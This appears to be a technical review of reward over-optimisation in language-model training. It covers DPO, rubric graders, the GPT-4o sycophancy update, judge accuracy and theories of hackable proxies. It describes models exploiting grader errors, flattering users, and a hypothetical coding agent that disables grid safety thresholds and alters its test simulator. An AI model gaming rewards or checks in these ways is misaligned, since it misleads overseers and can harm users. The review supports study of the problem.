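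As the models moved further from the base policy, their win rates rose and then fell. When they were allowed to move far from it, win rates peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest over-optimised less. With IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected outputs, the largest model showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well. Penalising length did not solve the problem, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

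Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to preference data that only loosely constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons, one favouring the first response over the second and the other the reverse. The loss is lowest when the policy treats those two responses equally. A policy that splits its probability between them achieves this, but so does one that almost always gives the third response, which appears in neither comparison. Real datasets cover a tiny share of all possible texts, so they allow many such solutions. In a small simulation, all three methods shifted substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

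An ordinary reward model has the same gaps in its training data, but a policy exploits them only when it is optimised for high scores. DPO changes the policy as it fits the comparisons, so a developer has to decide how long to train even without a separate search for high scores. The measurements are also limited because they use GPT-4's verdicts in place of human ones.

### Language models grading against rubrics

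Much recent training uses a general-purpose language model as the grader and gives it a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Because a rubric makes the standard explicit, it might leave less to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions.

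Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model against two graders, one weak (GPT-4o-mini) and one strong (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies, not used in the training, served as a reference panel. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong grader agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The weak grader's scores kept climbing, while the panel's levelled off and then slipped. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model peaked at step 200 and had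 lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

The strong grader did much better. The rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended. The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was crediting a criterion that required two things when the answer supplied only one. The graders also credited claims that the answer never made and accepted answers because they were on the right topic.

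Accurate grading didn't remove the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the untrained model with the medical model trained against the strong grader. The panel favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without one. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had become about one point more complete, but nearly three points less concise and almost a point less accurate.

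The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it might go wrong. Longer answers with more claims therefore scored well even though more of the claims were false. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, since they did not retrain with differently weighted rubrics, and they ran each configuration only once. Using a stronger grader still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

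The training grader in *OPD Before RL* (2026) could give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. At one checkpoint, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric score could not rank them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a grader. This let them reliably reproduce the divergence between proxy score and quality and identify when it began, which is hard when a grader has many unknown biases.

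Papers define the problem differently, so results like these need careful reading. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) counts a policy as reward hacking if the training grader scores it highly but a stronger grader from another model family gives it much lower scores on unfamiliar prompts. The two graders' scores can diverge in this way while true value is still rising, before over-optimisation has begun.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They put the rubric in the model's own prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. If training works, this difference should shrink as the model learns to answer as though it had the rubric. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The training score showed no such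 change and was close to its highest value at the end of every run.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over-optimisation has also affected the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

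OpenAI explained the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the new signal probably made the model even more flattering. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

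OpenAI's checks before release did not stop it. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

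The trial was a poor safeguard because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training. A model that had learned to earn approval in the moment would do well in the trial. The testers used a different standard, and theirs was the only check that found the problem.

This case is weaker evidence than the experiments. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, published no measurements of reward against quality, and had changed several things at once. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the new signal. But the thumbs-up ratings were genuine reactions from real users. The problem was that what users approved of in the moment differed from what OpenAI thought was good for them.

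### What a gold model leaves out

Gold-model experiments can't detect failures caused by wrong labels. The gold model both labels the comparisons and defines true value, so the labels are right by construction and the experiments measure only the gap between the proxy and the labels. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Real training has a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues cite an early experiment with human feedback in which a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. This satisfied the people watching, so a proxy that copied their judgements perfectly would have rewarded it too.

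The gold model may also be too similar to the proxy. In the 2022 experiments both were OpenAI language models of the same family, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated. Where the gold model shares a proxy's mistake, exploiting that mistake raises the gold score too. Both problems probably make the curves look too favourable, so true value by human standards could peak earlier than the gold score does.

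Panels of frontier models reduce the second problem but do not remove it. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another. But its verdict on the trained medical model reversed when the researchers removed the rubric, so even with good graders, whether they found that true value rose or fell depended on what they were asked.

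## Why accuracy does not predict the result of optimisation

Developers usually compare judges by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that a judge ranks in the right order. It is easy to measure because it requires only people's choices, not true values. But it gives every test pair equal weight, while the result of best-of-1,000 depends almost entirely on how accurately the judge scores the outputs it rates highest, which make up roughly a thousandth of what the base policy produces.

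The judge in the rare-exploit example ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly by this measure. It misranks a pair only when exactly one of the two outputs is an exploit, which happens in 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%, of pairs. Yet best-of-1,000 with this judge has an expected true value of −11.5. A judge whose noise is normally distributed, with the same variance as the true values, ranks only 75% of pairs correctly, but best-of-1,000 with that judge has an expected true value of +2.3.

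### Making exploits ten times rarer

Suppose the developers fix nine-tenths of the exploits, so that one output in 10,000 is still an exploit. Accuracy rises to 99.98%. With 0.9999 in place of 0.999, the earlier formula for the expected true value of best-of-n gives about 2.3 at n = 150 (0.9851 × 2.65 − 20 × 0.0149) and about −11.2 at n = 10,000 (0.3679 × 3.85 − 20 × 0.6321).

| n | Expected true value, 1 exploit in 1,000 | Expected true value, 1 exploit in 10,000 |
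|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 150 | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | −11.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | −20.0 | −11.2 |

With fewer errors, the best n rises from 20 to about 150 and the peak true value rises from 1.4 to 2.3, but the peak remains. The best n grows by less than a factor of ten because each extra draw adds less value when n is already large. If a fraction ε of outputs are exploits, best-of-n returns one about 63% of the time when n reaches 1/ε, however small ε is.

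The value of the improvement also depends on how hard the system optimises. At n = 20 the better judge adds 0.4 points of true value, and at n = 1,000 it adds 12.5. The difference in accuracy is 0.18 percentage points in both cases.

### What a small average error guarantees

A low average error on the base policy's outputs limits the error after optimisation if the optimised policy stays close to the base policy. Suppose the judge's average absolute error on the base policy's outputs is e, and the optimised policy makes no output more than C times as likely as the base policy does. Then the judge's average absolute error on the optimised policy's outputs is at most C × e.

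This also limits the policy's regret, which is how far its true value falls below that of the truly best policy within the limit C. If the chosen policy has the highest average proxy score within that limit, its regret is at most 2Ce, because the judge can overrate it by at most Ce and underrate the truly best policy by at most Ce.

Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so the proxy score of the selected output exceeds its true value by at most n × e on average. In the original rare-exploit example, e is 0.03. At n = 20 the bound is 0.6, and the actual gap is also about 0.6. At n = 1,000 the bound is 30 and the actual gap is 19. The bound is useful under light optimisation but becomes almost no use as optimisation gets heavier.

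A KL penalty doesn't restore the guarantee, because it limits the average increase in log-probability, not the increase for any single output. With β = 1, the exact solution multiplies the exploits' share of 0.001 by e^10, giving them a weight of about 22, while the ordinary outputs together get about 1.65. After rescaling, 93% of the policy's outputs are exploits, even though the judge's average error on the base policy was 0.03. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) cites a paper by Fluri, Lang and others on this general problem, subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret".

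### How well accuracy predicts results

Wen and colleagues measured the connection between a reward model's accuracy and the result of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 pairings. They measured each proxy's accuracy on prompts and responses from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. They also optimised an 8-billion-parameter language model against each reward model, using best-of-1,280 and, separately, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. For each pairing, they calculated the gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy as a share of the gain from optimising against the gold model directly.

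More accurate judges tended to give better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 means accuracy ranks the results perfectly and 0 means it gives no information about their ranking. But judges with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different results. This experiment probably overstates how well accuracy predicts results, since the judges differed only in how many random label errors they had learned from. Real judges also differ in the kinds of mistake they make.

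If a judge's only fault were independent normal noise, accuracy would predict everything. The earlier variance formula gives the share of any extra proxy score that is real value, and Wen and colleagues worked out how that share depends on accuracy. They solved their equation numerically, but it simplifies to

share of extra score that is real = cos²(π × accuracy)

An accuracy of 60% gives a share of 0.10, 75% gives 0.50 and 90% gives 0.90. Their best-of-n results included clear exceptions to this curve. True value hardly fell as n increased with one gold model, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy with another, although the accuracies were similar. They suggest that Goodhart effects other than noise were also involved.

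The strongest evidence that accuracy predicts the result of optimisation comes from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*. Most questions in their benchmark ask the judge to pick the one good response out of four. They also had 113 judges each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests, which covered skills including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The judges' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on this second task. However, best-of-16 is light optimisation, and 16 responses rarely include an exploit that occurs once in a thousand outputs.

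Reinforcement learning gave a different result when Malik and colleagues trained one starting policy against 17 judges. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Judges with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to around 60, so a better benchmark score made little difference within this range. Some of the highest-scoring judges did much worse. They came from a different line of models than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. The researchers advise developers to apply a high-scoring judge's training recipe to their own model instead of using the judge itself.

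Accuracy is more informative when it differs widely between judges. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) compared four judges with about 7 billion parameters each. Their accuracies on a cleaned set of test comparisons were 46%, 70%, 72% and 78%, and the policies trained against them finished in the same order, with average scores of −8.5, −8.2, −7.7 and −7.5. The order did not hold in every category. On helpfulness questions, the judge with 71% accuracy produced a better policy than the one with 80%. Four judges is a very small sample, but the result fits the pattern in *RewardBench 2*, where a low score was a useful sign of a poor result but a high score was only weak evidence of a good one.

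Reported correlations also depend on how researchers calculate them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether judges can follow individual users' preferences, and compares its ranking of judges with their rankings after optimisation. On a measure that gives most weight to the top places, the agreement was 0.92 for best-of-n and 0.93 for reinforcement learning, but the ordinary rank correlations were only 0.26 and 0.37. Two older benchmarks had rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.14 and still scored about 0.66 to 0.70 on the first measure, so a score above 0.9 on that measure is less impressive than it seems.

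### Accurate judges that teach slowly

Even a judge that ranks every pair correctly can give poor results in reinforcement learning. The further an output's score exceeds the policy's current average, the more the training algorithm raises that output's probability. If three typical answers score 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, the ranking may be perfect, but the differences are too small for the algorithm to change the probabilities much.

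Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into theorems. They define reward variance as the variance of the judge's scores over outputs sampled from the policy. They proved that the training time needed for a fixed gain in true value is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises this minimum time tenfold. Another theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output. For any starting policy of this kind, there is a perfectly accurate judge that makes learning arbitrarily slow and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate judge works because it scores one good output far above all the others, whose order hardly matters.

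The researchers then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several judges, with a separate reward model as the gold standard. Five judges had learned from different mixtures of data and correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. The researchers made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. They put all the judges' scores on a common scale so that larger numbers alone would not give any judge an advantage.

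The squeezed judge was perfectly accurate, but the policy trained on it improved much more slowly than those trained on less accurate judges. During the first passes through the prompts, one proxy worked better than the unaltered gold model. After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. A measure combining variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain. These figures come from only a few judges, including one built to make accuracy look uninformative, so the negative correlation does not justify preferring inaccurate judges.

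Accuracy mattered more in longer runs. With the imperfect judges, true value levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues also tried four publicly available judges on several language models. The judge with the greatest variance raised the proxy score most, but because it was inaccurate, true value rose no more than with the others. The best judge differed from one language model to another, so no single accuracy ranking could predict the best judge for every model.

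Closely spaced scores can slow a policy's learning, but they don't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate judge is therefore always the best choice for best-of-n, however close together its scores are. Slow learning is also a different failure from over-optimisation, since a policy that barely changes has little chance to find exploits.

### Errors that do no harm

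Accuracy also gives every misranked pair equal weight, but some errors hardly affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sorted a judge's errors by their effect on reinforcement learning. If the judge gives a bad output a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, the error is benign, because training generally won't make that output more common.

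Errors on very improbable outputs can be benign too. In a simplified model of training, Shang and colleagues proved that if the judge errs only on outputs that are rare enough at the start, the policy stays close to the one that training on true value would produce. This holds for a fixed amount of training. The required rarity grows exponentially with training time, so a long enough run loses the guarantee. Rare exploits may therefore take a long time to affect reinforcement learning, whereas best-of-n returns one as soon as it appears among the samples.

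Some of a judge's errors can help training. Suppose the best answer is rare and a mediocre one is common. Training on the true values makes the mediocre answer more common at first, and the policy can remain stuck on it for an arbitrarily long time. A judge that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score avoids this. The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained a small model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier, giving half marks for following either one could teach the model only the easy one, while giving marks only for following both could teach it both. In some cases, though, half marks worked better.

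Shang and colleagues used these ideas to adjust the accuracy measure so that a misranked pair does not count as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. They tested the adjusted measure with four language models and 13 judges, and it usually predicted the gain in true value better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, so errors on those responses are probably not the main reason accuracy predicted the gain so poorly.

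### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also choose the better response because of a feature that merely accompanies quality, which is the weakness behind causal Goodhart. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone upset about a bad presentation. One is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is cold and clinical. A judge that prefers the first because of its bullet points is still scored as correct.

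Two judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When researchers trained the same policy against each judge, the training reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B the policy kept improving on outside tests, while with RRM-32B its performance collapsed.

Lai and colleagues then had a stronger model compare the judges' reasons with reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The gaps were similar on the other two benchmarks. The researchers also calculated a stricter score, which counts a verdict only if both the choice and the reason are right. Across the judges they tested, this score correlated with the trained policy's performance at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with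 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from only a few judges, most of them variants of two Qwen models, and some had been trained to improve the stricter score. The judges' accuracies were also close together, so differences in accuracy could predict little. The comparison between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B is better evidence that equally accurate judges can differ in an important way, although it is a single pair.

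### Testing the outputs an optimiser reaches

A more useful test would measure the judge's errors on the outputs that optimisation produces. Developers could run best-of-n and have people rate the winners. This finds exploits efficiently because the search selects for them.

The improved judge has one exploit in 10,000 outputs. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit, people would have to check about 30,000 random outputs from the base policy. With best-of-1,000, about 9.5% of the winners are exploits, so people would need to check only 30 winners for the same chance, although the system would still have to generate and score 30,000 outputs.

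Experiments partly support testing judges on responses closer to those that optimisation produces. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results most closely when the test pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. For reinforcement learning, the most informative pairs compared a top response with a middling one. They think this is because reinforcement learning pushes the policy further, so the order of the best responses matters more. Razin and colleagues found that judges with high accuracy on a standard dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own outputs were poor for training and tended to cause over-optimisation.

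Wen and colleagues built test sets from the unoptimised policy's own responses, but accuracy on these sets did not consistently predict the result of optimisation better than accuracy on responses from a mixture of models. A random sample of responses from before optimisation would contain few of the outputs that become common afterwards.

The test should also record how large the worst errors are, because accuracy measures only how often the judge errs. In the original example, suppose the exploits had a true value of −1 instead of −20. The judge's pairwise accuracy would still be about 99.8%, but the expected true value of best-of-1,000 would be about +0.6 instead of −11.5.

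Finding no bad outputs in a sample of winners at n = 1,000 is only weak evidence about the winners at n = 10,000. Reinforcement learning also keeps changing which outputs are common, so developers would have to repeat the check as training continues. Raters must also be able to recognise a bad output, unlike those who were fooled by the robot hand.

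## How much a specification must contain if an agent maximises it

Some theorists assume that an agent maximises its objective without restraint and ask what the objective would have to contain for the result to be good, rather than testing a judge on the outputs that an optimiser reaches. The requirements they derive are demanding, and each depends heavily on its assumptions.

### Leaving out something valuable

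*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that omit something people care about. In its model, the world has L attributes, such as a video site's advertising revenue and the well-being of its users. People's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The designer gives a robot a proxy for this utility that depends on fewer than L attributes, and the robot maximises it.

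Two attributes are enough to show the effect. Suppose revenue A and well-being W can add up to at most 4, and a level x of either is worth 1 − e^(−x). Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and levels below zero quickly become very bad. The site starts with A = 0 and W = 4, and the robot maximises A alone.

| Revenue A | Well-being W | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.73 |
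| 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 6 | −2 | −5.4 |
| 10 | −6 | −401 |

Utility rises at first because the site started with too little revenue. After A = 2, each further unit of revenue reduces well-being by more than the revenue is worth, but the proxy gives the robot no reason to stop.

Theorem 2 of the paper gives the exact condition for this. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If that holds, and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete proxy ends with a utility of u or less, however low u is.

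The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those with a utility of at least u. Compactness ensures that such a state exists. From there, the robot can slightly reduce the omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with a utility of at least u, so its utility must be below u. A robot that reaches the highest proxy scores therefore also ends up with a utility below u.

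Either condition can fail. If well-being in the example could not drop below 0, the robot would stop at A = 4, with the same utility as at the start. If utility were 2A + W, every unit moved from well-being to revenue would be a net gain, and maximising revenue would be the right policy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns of a suitable kind are enough for compactness. Diminishing returns are plausible for most things people value, but it is less plausible that those things can fall without limit, at least when the system only writes chat replies.

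In the model, the omitted attributes also have no effect on the proxy, whereas a learned judge's scores usually depend slightly on anything that influenced its labellers. But the medical rubrics in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues came fairly close to this, because they gave so little weight to errors and unwanted material.

If the robot could hold every omitted attribute fixed, improving a suitable proxy would bring real gains, but the designer would first have to identify those attributes. People could also change the proxy as they watch the robot work. In the example, they would let it raise revenue to 2 and then switch it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated corrections like this can work if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

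### Never ranking a worse policy higher

An objective that includes every attribute can still put some options in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies could never mislead an optimiser, however it searched. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

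J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable. An unhackable proxy can give equal scores to policies that differ in true reward, but it never reverses their order.

Two kinds of proxy pass this test automatically. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so the designer must get the whole ranking right. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other kind of proxy can pass.

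Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable if the robot always follows a definite plan, because no plan that cleans fewer rooms scores higher than one that cleans more.

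This changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. Cleaning the whole house 60% of the time and doing nothing otherwise has an average true reward of 1.8 and proxy reward of 1.2, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Nearly every proxy fails in the same way. Suppose a pair of non-trivial rewards is unhackable, and that one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. A mixture follows the best policy with probability q and the worst one otherwise. As q goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's true and proxy rewards both rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. For any other policy, one value of q gives a mixture with the same true reward, and one gives a mixture with the same proxy reward. For cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, these values are 2/3 and 1/2. If the two values differ, any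 mixture with q between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which makes the pair hackable. In an unhackable pair, the two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank the policies identically.

This argument covers policies that can commit to one plan at the start. Theorem 1 extends the conclusion to policies that choose each action from the current state alone, and to any set of policies that contains an open region of policy space. The conclusion still holds if we consider only policies close to the highest proxy reward, because that set also contains an open region. The paper's abstract mentions only constant rewards as exceptions, but the theorem also allows equivalent rewards.

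Skalse and colleagues showed that finite sets of policies are less restrictive, because they allow unhackable proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition under which such proxies exist. The policies' visit counts (how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state) must not all lie on a straight line. With only two policies, for instance, they always do, and any proxy that doesn't tie the policies must either agree with the true reward or reverse it.

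The definition is so strict that failing it may not matter much. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and an optimiser is very unlikely to encounter that pair. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. A robot that maximises the proxy for the attic and bedroom cleans at least two rooms, which is a decent result.

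*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with true reward under a reference policy. It counts such a proxy as hackable only if maximising it gives a worse result than the reference policy. If the reference robot cleans each room with a probability of one half, it averages 1.5 rooms, so the proxy does not count as hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", but their theorem supports only the narrower claim that designers can't expect a proxy to be safe under every possible search. Designers therefore have to consider which policies the system will reach and how large the losses would be.

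### A minimum number of bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimated how much information about people's preferences a safe objective needs. Their result applies to what they call consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome. A deontological objective scores the actions themselves, as when developers train a model to imitate people. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but it also leaves the choice of method entirely to the agent.

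One of Marklund and colleagues' examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. A designer who foresaw these changes could penalise them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

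In the model, each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer first fixes a proxy reward. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

An uninformed policy contains no information about either the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would follow such a policy, and would probably fall over and lie there. V₀ is the highest expected true reward of any uninformed policy, and it represents a useless but harmless result.

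A highly capable agent that maximises an uninformed reward function, such as the output of an untrained network, could do far worse than the fallen robot, because it might rearrange the world to satisfy an arbitrary pattern. Marklund and colleagues assume that the true reward in this case averages close to zero, even for the best such function. Let b be that average plus half the standard deviation. An expected true reward below the safety threshold v counts as catastrophic, and v can be anywhere from b to V₀.

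The last ingredient is attainability. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be real. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least v, then

I ≥ (1/p) × [ v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)) ]

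where I is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, or how many bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. If the designer conveys these preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least I bits long. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that these rewards are independent of what the environment makes attainable.

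Suppose v is 0.5 and b is 0.01. Then the bracket is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a thousand, the proxy needs at least 2,330 bits, and if p is one in a million, it needs about 2.3 million. A person's choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, so a designer using only comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them in the second case. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000. Reducing b to one in a million raises the bracket only to about 9 bits, so attainability affects the result much more.

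A simplified case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose one outcome in 100 is safe, and the designer wants the agent's choice to be safe at least half the time. Suppose also that the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which is attainable in the real environment. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in that group. Because the designer doesn't know which group it is, the proxy needs at least a 50% chance of ranking a safe outcome first in each group. Raising that chance from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group, and information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the total is at least a million times 2.33 bits.

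The amount of information the theorem requires is necessary but not sufficient. A proxy could contain far more bits than this minimum and still rank a disastrous outcome highest.

### How far generalisation weakens the bound

Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for the coding agent. They suppose that one outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need millions or billions of safe outcomes in case some could not be reached.

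That estimate looks too high for this formula. The bracket depends on how many bits it takes to identify some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe that outcome in full. If one record in 1,000 were safe, about 10 bits would be enough to identify a safe one, however long the records were. Safe records could be extremely rare among all possible strings of characters, because most strings are gibberish, but a short rule can exclude gibberish. The theorem's independence assumption doesn't allow for such rules.

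Under that assumption, knowing that one outcome is good tells us nothing about another, even if the two differ by a single character. Preferences like these have no short description, so a safe proxy unsurprisingly needs many bits. If the true reward were instead a weighted sum of 1,000 known features, with each weight stored in 20 bits, then 20,000 bits would specify it completely, however low the attainability. Human preferences are surely more complicated than that, but they have far more structure than independent draws.

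Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into known clusters. Outcomes within a cluster have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cluster, meaning the chance that a capable agent can reach any outcome in it.

They argue that grouping similar outcomes into clusters hardly helps. If the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are attainable or unattainable together, a cluster is no easier to reach than one of its members, and the bound doesn't change. If instead each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and a cluster contains a million outcomes, the agent can reach the cluster about 63% of the time, and the bound in the numerical example falls from 2.3 million bits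 to 3.7 bits.

Real cases probably lie between these extremes, and where each one lies depends on how broad the clusters can be. A capable agent could almost certainly find some way to keep a grid running. But "the grid keeps running" also covers outcomes in which the agent has disabled the safety thresholds, so the true reward varies within that cluster. Dividing the cluster into smaller ones fixes this but makes each one harder to attain. A learned judge can also generalise across clusters. It might learn from other machinery that disabling safety devices is bad and apply that to the grid. Theorem 2 does not account for this, and Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

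Knowing where the feedback is unreliable can also reduce the information needed. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers feedback that is wrong in a fraction α of situations, and two possible worlds whose true rewards differ only in those situations. With a limited number of informative queries, a learner can't reliably tell which world it is in unless it can recognise the unreliable situations and direct its queries to them. Finding each unreliable situation takes 1/α draws on average, or 1,000 if α is 0.1%.

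The theorems also leave out how a judge recognises value. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) lists conditions that a model must meet to help evaluate a common argument that nearly any goal, pursued to the extreme, would cause human extinction. For example, concepts such as "humans" and "harm" must not be basic elements of the model, and it must be possible to modify or dismantle almost any part of the environment. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the argument is right, and they warn that a model meeting all their conditions might be too complex to analyse. The models described here attach true value directly to attributes, actions or outcomes. They can show how much value a judge's mistakes might lose, but not how often a judge trained on human data would make them.

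The theorems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* don't support the abstract's claim that the results extend to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". The theorems assume that the designer fixes the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then maximises it fully. Developers often stop training early and deploy a model whose weights no longer change. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model is safe, and expect that a designer who kept updating the proxy during deployment could do better.

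### A weak proxy and a little optimisation

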